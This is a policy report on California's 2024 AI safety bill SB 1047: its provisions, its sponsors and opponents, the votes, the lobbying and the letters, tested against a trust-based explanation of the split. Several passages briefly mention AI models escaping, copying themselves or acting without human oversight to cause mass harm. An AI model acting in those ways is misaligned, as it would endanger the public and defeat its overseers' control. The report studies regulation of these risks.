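# California's SB 1047: How Support and Opposition Followed Trust in Regulators, Companies and Open-Source Developers

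## What SB 1047 would have required, and why trust mattered to judging it

Senate Bill 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive artificial intelligence models to take precautions against catastrophe. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it, and three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Both houses passed it at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. According to Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, so a state law on this subject would have directly affected much of the industry.

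The bill split the AI industry. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while the AI developer Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). One explanation for the wider fight is that people took sides based less on how dangerous they thought AI was than on whom they trusted with it: state regulators, AI companies, or the open-source developers who publish models for anyone to use. Testing that explanation first requires knowing which powers the bill would have given to whom.

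### Which models, and which harms

The text that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a model counted if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and, by the developer's estimate, cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. A company could also become the developer of a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it further on new data, if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A startup that trained its own model for $20 million, or built an app on someone else's, would have had no developer's duties. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of an earlier version, described the targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known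 to exist".

From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the threshold for computing operations every year. It could not have changed the $100 million training-cost threshold, which the bill adjusted only for inflation. Regulators could therefore have extended the bill to models trained with less computing, but not to models below the cost threshold.

The disasters in view were "critical harms", and the list had four entries:

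- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
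- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The California Legislature also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from combining the model with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the damage. Ordinary deepfakes, biased hiring software and lost jobs fell outside the definition. The clause on "other grave harms" left the most room for interpretation, and how worrying that is depends a good deal on who interprets it.

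### What a developer would have had to do

Before training began, a developer would have needed cybersecurity strong enough to protect the model from theft and sabotage, even by well-resourced attackers such as foreign intelligence services. It would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training of a covered model and the running of that model and every copy the developer controlled. The press called this a "kill switch". If a company published an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter), it would have had no way to remotely shut down the copies on other people's machines, and the bill would not have required one.

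The bill centred on the safety and security protocol, a written plan for preventing critical harm that the developer, not the state, would have produced. The plan had to set out tests for whether the model, or altered versions of it, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to describe when the developer would order a shutdown, and be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company was following it. Senior staff would have been responsible for carrying out the plan, and the company would have had to review it every year. The public would have seen a version with trade secrets and security-sensitive passages redacted. The Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, could have requested the full version, but the bill exempted that copy from California's public records law. The public would therefore have had to rely on the Attorney General to assess the redacted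 passages well.

To release a model, a developer would also have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. The bill would have prohibited commercial or public release if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Most of these duties were subject to the legal standard of "reasonable care", meaning the care a prudent person would take. The developer would have decided whether to release a model without needing state approval, and the Attorney General could have challenged that decision in court.

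These duties also applied to some copies of the model, which the bill called "derivatives": unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and certain fine-tuned copies. The drafting is awkward because, read literally, a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million is neither a covered model nor a derivative. The protocol still had to explain how the developer's tests allowed for later modification, including fine-tuning, regardless of its cost.

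### Who would have checked

From 1 January 2026, every developer of a covered model would have had to hire an independent auditor once a year, give the auditor the unredacted documents, and publish a redacted report. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's parameters, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, if such events demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

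The bill would also have required owners of very large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to cut them off. The size threshold for a cluster was 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a machine performs 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

The whistleblower provisions were broader than the rest of the bill. They would have protected employees, contractors, unpaid safety advisers and corporate officers who went to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. A worker could have reported a model below the size thresholds, even if the employer had broken no law, as long as the worker had reasonable cause to believe the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies would also have had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who used it.

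The Attorney General could have sued for penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that means up to $10 million, then up to $30 million. These penalties applied only where a violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The bill set no such condition for injunctions, so the state could have asked a judge to step in earlier. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, courts would have considered, among other things, how its protocol compared with those of companies with similar models, so the industry's own practices would have helped set the legal standard.

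A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the Government Operations Agency's rules on computing thresholds and audits, and its guidance on preventing harm. The governor would have appointed five members: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and infrastructure cybersecurity. Legislative leaders would have appointed the other four. Members could not have held a financial interest in any company the Board regulated. The Board would not have licensed models. Earlier versions of the bill also included a separate enforcement office, the Frontier Model Division, which the final version removed.

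The last part of the bill was CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers, startups and community groups who could not afford the machines that large companies own. The final bill only set up a 14-member consortium to write a framework for the cluster, preferably inside the University of California, and even that depended on the legislature funding it. The idea had support on both sides. An early Senate analysis in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) records that the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, praised CalCompute in the same letter in which it opposed the bill. The analysis also quotes a warning that private donations to the cluster would probably come from the companies being regulated and could give them leverage over their regulator. The plan for CalCompute survived the veto, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* lists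 a framework report due to the legislature by 1 January 2027.

### From introduction to veto

The bill changed a great deal in the legislature. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists ten rounds of amendment between March and August. *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024) gives the votes, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) gives the date the bill reached the governor.

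| Date in 2024 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill |
| 20 March | First round of amendments |
| 21 May | The Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| 18 June | The Assembly's privacy committee hears it |
| 15 August | Wiener makes large changes after advice from industry |
| 22 August | Last round of amendments |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes it, 48–16 |
| 29 August | The Senate approves the amended text |
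| 9 September | The bill reaches the governor |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it, objecting that it picked out models by size and ignored how people use them |

Bustamante gives the second Senate vote as 30–9, while *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives it as 29–9. The bill passed under either count.

### Trust and risk estimates

In this report, a *risk estimate* is a person's stated view of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. *Institutional trust* is the expectation that an institution will use its power competently and in good faith. The definition includes both competence and good faith because someone may think the Attorney General is honest and still doubt that a state law office can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

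Trust also means trusting someone to do something in particular. In their review of research on political trust, Citrin and Stoker put this as "A trusts B to do X". With SB 1047, people could trust regulators to enforce the bill sensibly, companies to test their models and hold back the dangerous ones without a law, or open-source developers to use and alter published models responsibly. A person can trust any, all or none of these groups, and many people trust neither the state government nor tech companies.

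*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative US survey from 2023 and found that people with more trust in government were more favourable to regulating AI, while people with more trust in AI companies were less so. Alongside trust, perceived risk predicted support for both mild measures, such as slowing development, and outright bans. But the survey predates the bill and covered ordinary Americans' views on regulation in general, so it doesn't explain why companies, researchers and legislators supported or opposed SB 1047. It also didn't measure trust in open-source developers.

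### A rule for weighing the bill

A small piece of arithmetic makes it easier to see where trust gets in. The rule below is an illustration devised here; nobody in the fight is known to have used it. Support the bill if

p × L × r > C + a

Here p is the chance of a catastrophe, L is the loss if it happens, and r is the share of that risk the bill would remove. On the other side, C is the cost of complying plus the value of any useful research the bill would slow or stop, and a is the expected harm from officials misusing state power or making mistakes with it.

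Suppose L is 1,000 and C is 1, in the same arbitrary units. Ana thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1%. She expects the bill to remove 20% of the risk and does not fear the regulators, so her a is zero. Her expected benefit is 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.2 = 2, against a cost of 1, so she supports the bill. Ben thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10%, but he expects the bill to remove only 0.5% of the risk, and he sets a at 0.5. His expected benefit is 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.005 = 0.5, against a cost of 1.5, so he opposes it.

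If Ana and Ben swapped risk estimates, Ana would still support the bill and Ben would still oppose it. At 10%, Ana's figures would be 20 for the bill and 1 against it. At 1%, Ben's would be 0.05 for and 1.5 against. If his other numbers stayed the same, Ben would find the bill worthwhile only if he put the chance of catastrophe above 30%.

The risk estimate still matters. With everything else fixed, a higher p always strengthens the case for the bill. Ana would stop supporting it if her estimate fell to 0.5%, and someone who puts p at zero has no reason to support it, however much they trust regulators. The example shows only that a tenfold difference in p can matter less than differences in the other terms.

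Trust in regulators lowers a, and it raises r because a competent Attorney General gets more safety out of the same text. Trust in companies can lower r, because a law requiring them to test their models and hold back the dangerous ones removes very little risk if they would do so anyway. Senator Scott Wiener's office had presented the bill as writing into law commitments that the largest companies had already made. After the veto, his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* argued that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". So r looks larger to people who expect companies to break their word when money is at stake than to people who expect them to keep it. But the bill let companies write their own protocols and hire their own auditors. People who distrust companies deeply enough will expect empty protocols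 and friendly audits, and r then shrinks again unless the state can detect both.

Trust in open-source developers mainly affects C. If the people who download and alter models overwhelmingly do useful things with them, then anything that makes companies hesitate to publish models prevents a lot of useful work. But if a few of them are likely to strip out the safeguards and build weapons, that hesitation is part of the bill's purpose.

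The main weakness of this approach is that r does not measure only trust. In the example, r largely determines Ben's position, since he would still oppose the bill if his a were zero, 0.5 against 1. He might have arrived at 0.5% because he thinks officials are incompetent, or because he thinks that training cost is a poor guide to danger, that current tests cannot find the dangerous abilities, or that a shutdown is useless once copies have spread. The last three are views on technical design, and he could hold them all while trusting the Attorney General completely. His vote alone would not reveal which explanation is right, but his stated reasons might, as might his response to changes in the bill.

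### What each explanation predicts

If trust explains the fight over SB 1047, people with similar estimates of AI risk should have disagreed about the bill depending on how they viewed the institutions involved. Supporters would be those who distrust companies and have some faith in the state. Some opponents would fear AI but also fear a clumsy or captured regulator, and some supporters would be fairly calm about AI but think companies shouldn't assess their own safety.

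The explanation from risk estimates is simpler and easier to refute. It predicts that supporters should mostly be the people who gave the highest estimates, since someone who thinks catastrophe is likely should be willing to accept an imperfect bill. Every prominent opponent with a high estimate and every supporter with a low one therefore counts against it.

One explanation is that positions followed commercial interest. Companies that expected to train covered models would then oppose the bill, as would startups and investors who depend on free downloadable models, while groups with nothing to lose would be free to support it. This alone doesn't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have faced the same legal duties, took different positions. Their interests may still have differed, because a company that already did most of what the bill demanded would have spent less to comply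 and might have gained if its rivals had to catch up. The Chamber of Progress argued in the analysis on CalMatters that the bill would entrench the largest incumbents, yet Google and Meta opposed it. Interest is also hard to distinguish from trust, since a company with money at stake has good reason to present its objection as concern about regulators.

If the bill's design explains the fight, opponents should object to particular clauses and drop their objections when those clauses change. They should also be willing to back a different bill that gives the state comparable power. If trust explains the fight, amendments should still change people's positions, but the amendments that matter will be different. People who object to the design will care whether the thresholds and tests identify the dangerous models, while people who distrust the state will care more about whether a new office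 gets to set them, and may stay opposed after the engineers are satisfied.

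## Who stood on each side: registered positions, votes and money

When a California legislative committee hears a bill, its staff publish an analysis that ends with a register of the organisations that wrote in support or opposition. The legislature also publishes how each member voted on the floor, and companies that pay lobbyists must disclose it. These records make it easy to find out who took which side on SB 1047, at least among those who put their position in writing. They are much less useful for finding out why, because the register lists organisations without their reasons.

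### How the sponsors came together

In Sacramento, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that helps draft it and campaigns for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of a research non-profit founded by Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who also advised Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, on safety. Encode Justice began as a group of teenagers who thought young people should have a say on AI. Economic Security California Action, which appears in the registers as Economic Security Project Action, is a progressive group that wants the benefits of AI to reach more people.

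The most detailed account of how the bill's backers joined forces comes from Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. He supported the bill and relies mostly on anonymous people in the campaign, so his account is best read as the campaign's version. He quotes a New York Times report that Wiener got the idea for the bill at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the future of the technology. Alexander adds that an ex-girlfriend of his had explained AI risk to Wiener in person. CalCompute, the public computing cluster, was Economic Security's idea. Alexander writes that somebody "apparently" made a deal to put it in the same bill as the safety rules, but he gives no names or dates.

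The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis from April 2024 fits that story. The version of the bill that the committee heard, dated 20 March, already contained both halves, and the sponsors defended different halves in their letters. The Center for AI Safety wrote about extinction and models that might copy themselves, while Encode Justice wrote about testing and cybersecurity. In the passage that the committee printed, Economic Security California Action complained, without mentioning catastrophe, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled both the cloud computing and the large models that smaller companies need, and could offer better prices to the businesses they favoured. It was defending a rule in the spring versions of the bill that would have made cloud companies and developers of covered models publish uniform prices.

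So the sponsors did not have to agree about how dangerous AI was. One worried about losing control of machines and another about the price of computing, but neither trusted large companies to behave well if left alone. The trust explanation predicts alliances like this, but ordinary bargaining also produces them, since each group gets its own item into the bill and accepts the others'. Alexander's account doesn't include enough detail to tell which explanation is right.

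### The committee registers

The Senate Judiciary Committee listed 41 supporters and nine opponents in April. By 18 June, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill, there were 39 supporters and 19 opponents. Two other groups would support the bill if Wiener amended it, and two more would oppose it unless he did.

The small drop in supporters probably doesn't reflect a loss of support, because each register covers only letters to one committee. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and a district council of the Iron Workers union both appear in April but not in June, with no sign that either had changed its position. The growth in opponents looks more meaningful because it included whole industries that had not appeared in the spring.

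About a dozen of the June supporters were AI safety research groups or student societies, such as Redwood Research, FAR AI and MIT AI Alignment. Small technology companies made up much of the rest, including Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant. Two venture capital funds, Mythos Ventures and Lionheart Ventures, also supported the bill. Supporters from outside the technology world included the Latino Community Foundation, SEIU California (the state arm of the service employees' union) and a branch of the progressive network Indivisible.

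The opponents were almost all trade associations. Some were obvious opponents, such as the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer and Communications Industry Association. But the June register also lists the California Land Title Association, the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance and the Flasher Barricade Association, whose members put up barriers around roadworks. These groups had no obvious stake in a law about models trained with 10^26 operations. The most likely explanation is that business groups in Sacramento sign each other's letters, and the Chamber of Commerce did write on behalf of a coalition. These groups may also dislike new state rules in general, which would count as distrust of regulators, but we can't tell from the register whether they opposed the bill out of conviction or as a favour to allies.

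Neither register lists Google, Meta, OpenAI or any other company close to the bill's thresholds. Their trade associations wrote instead. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a late-August appeal for no votes, the coalition said that many of its members had signed the White House's voluntary commitments on AI, which the largest AI companies had also signed. A reader of the June register alone would conclude that the bill's opponents were insurers, advertisers and petrol stations, with no frontier AI developer among them.

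Registers also give every name one line, whether it is a union with hundreds of thousands of members or White Space Marketing Group. Chapman University is listed as a supporter, without any indication of who at the university decided that. The two groups listed as "support if amended", the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, both campaign for civil liberties and are usually wary of state power. Their entries don't specify which amendments they wanted.

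### Companies, celebrities and members of Congress

By late August, OpenAI, Meta and Google were opposing the bill in their own names, and xAI was supporting it. Anthropic moved towards support after Wiener adopted several of its suggestions, according to Fortune (2024). Some lists wrongly include OpenAI among the supporters, an understandable mistake because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

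The loudest opposition came from investors. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large stakes in AI start-ups, ran the most public and confrontational campaign against the bill, according to Alexander, though he doubts that it had the most influence. Y Combinator, which funds and trains young start-ups, also opposed the bill, as did its chief executive, Garry Tan, and the investors Reid Hoffman and Ron Conway. Some groups of open-source developers opposed it too.

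The bill also had famous supporters, including Elon Musk. SAG-AFTRA, the union of film and television performers, and the National Organization for Women both wrote to the governor in favour of it. Encode Justice recruited more than a hundred SAG-AFTRA members to back the bill publicly. According to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, supporters also included former researchers from OpenAI and Google, both of which opposed it.

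Alexander, who was glad of the actors' help, thought their union's letter read as if it came from people who worried about AI copying their voices and taking their jobs, and who would sign almost anything against AI. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, went further and wrote that some of the actors dismissed the possibility of catastrophe and backed the bill anyway. SB 1047 contained no protections for their voices or jobs. A separate bill on using the likenesses of dead performers was up for a vote the same week, as CalMatters (2024) reported. So at least some supporters seem to have thought the risk was low and strongly disliked AI companies, which fits the trust explanation. But performers who fear for their income also have a financial reason to support any law that restrains AI companies, and we can't tell from the signatures which motive mattered more.

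Opposition from Democrats in Congress surprised the bill's supporters most. Several members of California's delegation signed a letter against it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, issued a separate statement. Pelosi represented San Francisco, as Wiener did in the state senate. Alexander lists possible reasons for her opposition, including her friends and donors in the technology industry, her investments, and a rumoured contest between Wiener and her daughter for her seat. He calls some of these conspiratorial and has no document for any of them. Her stated reasons belong with the other letters. The rest are gossip, and they show how quickly people on the losing side of a fight start explaining their opponents by motive.

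Positions on SB 1047 did not closely follow national party loyalties. Musk and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz all endorsed Donald Trump that summer, but Musk supported the bill and they opposed it. Service workers also supported it, and the socialist magazines *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs* covered it sympathetically, which surprised Alexander. Pelosi opposed the bill, as did the California Chamber of Commerce.

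### The roll calls

Inside the legislature, party mattered more. All four legislators who put their names to the bill were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. For months almost nobody voted against it, and four committees approved it between April and June without a no vote, according to FastDemocracy's record of the bill's history, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

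Legislators often oppose a bill by not voting. On 16 May all five Democrats on the Senate Appropriations Committee voted yes and neither of the two Republicans voted, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047*. Five days later the full Senate passed the bill 32–1, with seven senators not recorded. Republicans held eight of the 40 seats at the time, so all seven could have been Republicans, though the totals don't show whether they were. The apparent consensus may partly reflect a minority party that had not yet decided the bill was worth fighting.

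The Assembly vote on 28 August allows a closer look, because the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) prints every name. It doesn't print parties, but matching the names to their parties gives this:

| | Yes | No | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46 | 7 | 9 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 48 | 16 | 15 |

Assembly votes on SB 1047 mostly followed party lines, even if Musk's and Pelosi's positions did not. Among members who voted, 87% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans were in favour.

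Party still leaves much of the vote unexplained. Two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted yes. Of the 62 Democrats, seven opposed a fellow Democrat's bill and nine didn't vote. Not voting draws less attention than voting no but has the same effect, because a bill needs 41 yes votes, a majority of the Assembly's 80 seats, however many members take part.

Most of the 15 members who didn't vote on SB 1047 were probably there that afternoon and chose not to vote on it. The Journal records 77 votes on the bill immediately before it and 77 on the one immediately after, all of them yes. Thirteen of the 15, seven Democrats and six Republicans, voted on both of those bills. The other two, both Democrats, missed all three votes and may have been away.

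Jacqui Irwin was one of the seven Democrats who voted no. Her own AI bill that year, AB 2013, would make developers publish information about their training data, so she evidently didn't oppose AI regulation in general. She may have doubted this bill's design, distrusted the new state bodies it would create or responded to something local to her district, but the roll call doesn't show which.

The Senate voted again on 29 August, because the Assembly had changed the text, and passed the bill 30–9. Only one senator had voted no in May, even though Wiener had since softened the bill at the industry's request. The increase is some evidence that the clauses he removed were not legislators' main objection. But the new no votes may have come from senators who had kept quiet in May and were now voicing an objection they already held. By August the bill was famous, the business lobby had more than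 doubled its list of names, and voting no had become politically useful.

Published totals vary slightly for both the Assembly and Senate votes. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gave the Assembly result as 49–15, and Alexander repeats that figure. The official count, in the Journal, is 48–16. The legislative history confirms 30–9 for the Senate.

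### Lobbying, donations and conflicts of interest

Fortune reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on the bill. California requires employers of lobbyists to report their total lobbying spending each quarter and list the bills they lobbied on, but not to break down the spending by bill. The filings therefore don't show how much each organization spent on SB 1047 or how extensively it lobbied on the bill.

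Supporters had money as well. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had given the Center for AI Safety millions of dollars before the bill existed. The donors were already worried about AI catastrophe, so the money is better evidence of what they believed than of what they hoped to earn. The funding meant the campaign didn't rely only on volunteers, but its grassroots side was small. Accountable Tech, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, asked Californians to call their Assembly members, who represent 80 districts, before the final vote and reported dozens of calls.

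The donations that supporters complained about most dated from 2021. When Governor Newsom faced a recall vote that year, Conway gave $200,000 to the campaign to keep him in office and helped rally the technology industry behind it. Alexander ranks Conway first among the people to whom Newsom owed favours, and says that he apparently lobbied against SB 1047. The gift cannot have been payment for vetoing the bill, which nobody had written yet, but it can explain why a governor would take a donor's call. Although he supported the bill, Alexander also concedes that Conway's AI investments were no bigger than many other people's, and that Conway may just have believed the bill would hold back innovation.

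Each side accused the other of hidden interests, and the case against Hendrycks was more detailed. He had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for weaknesses, and SB 1047 would have required developers to hire outside auditors. Critics said he stood to profit from a bill his own organisation was sponsoring. Hendrycks responded by giving up his shares, which Alexander values at about $20 million.

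Alexander seems too quick to treat the accusation as trolling. Someone who owns part of a testing company and sponsors a law that requires testing has a conflict of interest, whatever his motives, and critics were entitled to point it out. But his response cost him a great deal, and people who want a law for the money do not usually give up the money to save the law. This is about the strongest evidence of motive that anyone in this fight produced, though it covers only one man. It also does not address his role as an adviser to xAI, which backed the bill even though the bill might have regulated it.

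On the other side, a similar accusation concerned Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who wrote an article in Fortune against the bill. The letter from members of Congress and Pelosi's statement both cited her article prominently. Alexander quotes an account pointing out that neither mentioned that Li had founded a billion-dollar AI company whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz. Readers of the letter should have been told this, but it doesn't show that the investment produced her opinion. Investors look for founders who share their views, so Li and Andreessen Horowitz may have agreed about regulation before the firm invested.

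### Whether commercial interest explains the split

The simplest commercial explanation is that an organisation's position depended on whether it would have had to obey the law. Nobody was covered yet in the summer of 2024. The Assembly's privacy committee estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computing power needed for the bill to apply. But it was fairly clear who was approaching that threshold, so the organisations can be sorted by whether the bill's duties would have applied to them.

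| | Opposed | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to train a covered model | Google, Meta, OpenAI | xAI; Anthropic, cautiously |
| Small AI companies and investors in them | Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz | Elicit, Mythos Ventures, Lionheart Ventures |
| No AI models to train | Land title, fuel and road-barrier associations | SEIU California, SAG-AFTRA |

Every row has names on both sides. If direct cost had determined positions, the top row would be entirely on the left and the others mostly on the right. Musk's company faced the same audits and possible penalties as OpenAI. The start-ups that Y Combinator spoke for were mostly far below the cost thresholds, as Wiener repeatedly pointed out.

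The explanation is stronger if it includes indirect costs. Many start-ups build their products on models that Meta and others give away. If the bill made Meta reluctant to release its next model, those start-ups would lose a free alternative to renting one from a competitor, and their investors would lose too. On this view, a $2 million start-up had a sensible commercial reason to oppose a bill that did not directly regulate it. This probably accounts for much of the opposition from Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, without assuming that anyone misread the bill.

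This explanation doesn't fit the start-ups that supported the bill as well. Elicit and many of the others on the June register were also small companies that would have benefited from a good supply of cheap models. Several of them seem to differ in their origins. Elicit, for example, grew out of a non-profit that worked on AI safety. Their support looks more like a conviction about risk than a calculation about suppliers, which favors the rival explanation based on risk estimates over the one based on trust.

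Commercial self-interest could also explain Musk's support, though less easily. xAI was a newcomer chasing OpenAI and Google, and a company that is behind may welcome anything that slows the leaders down. But the bill would have slowed xAI too, and with fewer lawyers it might have found the paperwork harder. Musk had also been warning about AI for years before he had an AI company to protect.

The commercial explanation now fits either position, since opposition can be attributed to fear of the cost and support to hope of hurting rivals. A company's position therefore can't confirm the theory, which is useful only when it predicts positions in advance. The simple version did, and it was right about Google, Meta and OpenAI but wrong about xAI and Anthropic.

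Some opponents thought the largest AI companies secretly wanted the bill. The Chamber of Progress's warning about entrenched incumbents was odd, since its corporate partners include two of those incumbents, Amazon and Google. Alexander pointed out that three of the biggest AI companies then came out against the bill. He is mostly right that this undercuts the theory. A company can publicly oppose a law and still benefit from it, but it doesn't normally hire lobbyists to stop a law it wants.

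Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of SB 1047, supported the bill because it thought the same incumbents were too powerful. It and one of the bill's opponents both took their positions in the name of small companies. They disagreed about whether a state law would restrain Google or end up benefiting it, which is a disagreement about institutions more than about money.

Financial interest best explains the opposition of the three large companies and the investors behind the start-ups, which together supplied most of the lobbying power against the bill. It explains least well the positions of Anthropic and OpenAI, which sold much the same product but took different sides.

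## What the letters said about regulators and companies

The best source for the reasons behind these positions is the letters that companies, trade groups, researchers, unions and members of Congress sent to Wiener, the legislature and Newsom in the summer of 2024. If trust determined people's positions, supporters' letters should complain about AI companies, and opponents' letters should complain about the officials who would have enforced the law.

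### How far to believe a lobbying letter

People who write to politicians choose the argument most likely to persuade them, which may not be the one that convinced the writers themselves. On 6 September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024), writing for itself and 13 other business groups, asked Newsom for a veto and quoted his warning at a Berkeley symposium against chasing "a shiny object". The quotation is good evidence of what the Chamber thought would persuade Newsom, but much weaker evidence of what its members feared.

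Some letters also contain copied text. The venture capital industry's trade association, NVCA (2024), told an Assembly committee chair that the bill would have "severe unintended consequences that could stifle innovation". That phrase is part of a 27-word passage that also appears in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, which had a different group of signers, so the two letters are not independent opinions. Supporters shared material too. When opponents warned that companies would leave California, Wiener, a group of professors and two former OpenAI employees all replied that the law would apply to anyone who did business in the state.

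Nearly every opponent also claimed to share the bill's goal. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) granted that government had an "important and appropriate role" in regulating AI. But a group that cared nothing for safety would have written the same, since dismissing the risk of mass casualties would not win over a senator.

A statement deserves more weight if making it hurt the writer's own interests, or if the writer made it for some purpose other than influencing the debate over SB 1047. A few of the letters meet one of these conditions, and most of those came from people who had worked at AI companies.

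### Supporters' distrust of the companies

One of the clearest statements of distrust in AI companies is an open letter that does not mention SB 1047. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), published on 4 June, said that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that their custom-made governance structures would not be enough to change this. Thirteen current and former employees signed it, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI.

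The signers also complained that the companies knew a great deal about what their systems could do and how well the safeguards worked, but had only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signers were legal. The final text of SB 1047 would have covered reports of such risks. The signers asked the companies to promise four things, including an anonymous reporting channel and an end to agreements that stopped staff from criticising their employer over risk.

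Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened their June analysis of the bill with three paragraphs from the letter. They described the bill's duties as the least Californians should expect from "an industry claiming to have their best interests at heart".

Two of the signers, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), later wrote about the bill directly in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* on 23 August, two days after OpenAI came out against it. They said they had resigned because they "lost trust" that the company would develop AI "safely, honestly, and responsibly". Some of their examples concern OpenAI's competence. They said that it released GPT-4 in India too early, against its own safety procedures, and that it suffered a major security breach. They also questioned its good faith, writing that it had told departing staff to give up the right ever to criticise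 it or lose vested shares worth millions of dollars. They said its objections to the bill were not "in good faith" either.

Resigning is stronger evidence of sincerity than signing a coalition letter. But people who resign over safety are bound to be among those who trust the company least, and colleagues who trusted it had no reason to write to state officials. Saunders and Kokotajlo were also very worried about AI itself. They thought the only reason OpenAI's failures had not caused a catastrophe was that nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system. Someone with that view might have supported the bill even if OpenAI had behaved well.

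In September, a broader group of about 120 current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement of support, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They included Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI smarter than humans. Rob Keele, the head of legal at xAI, also signed. The current employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta who signed publicly contradicted their employers. In the passages Axios printed, the signatories warn of biological weapons and cyberattacks and call it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test their models, but they don't complain about those employers. Their support seems to reflect a high estimate of the risk more than a low opinion of companies.

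Four academics made both arguments in a letter on 7 August 2024. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have each won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Lawrence Lessig is a Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, they called the risks "probable and significant enough" to make safety testing necessary, and thought some could appear within years. They added that nobody should "blindly trust companies" that promised to put safety first while having "massive incentives to do otherwise".

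To show that the bill was mild, the professors pointed out that it had no licensing and relied on companies to assess their own risks. But later in the letter they cited Boeing as an example of the horrific results when regulators let an industry regulate itself, which makes self-assessment look like a poor remedy. Their position is consistent only if outsiders would catch what a company missed or hid, and the professors did put particular weight on the whistleblower rules. They said much less about why the state would handle a whistleblower's report well, beyond recalling that California had led the country on green energy and consumer privacy.

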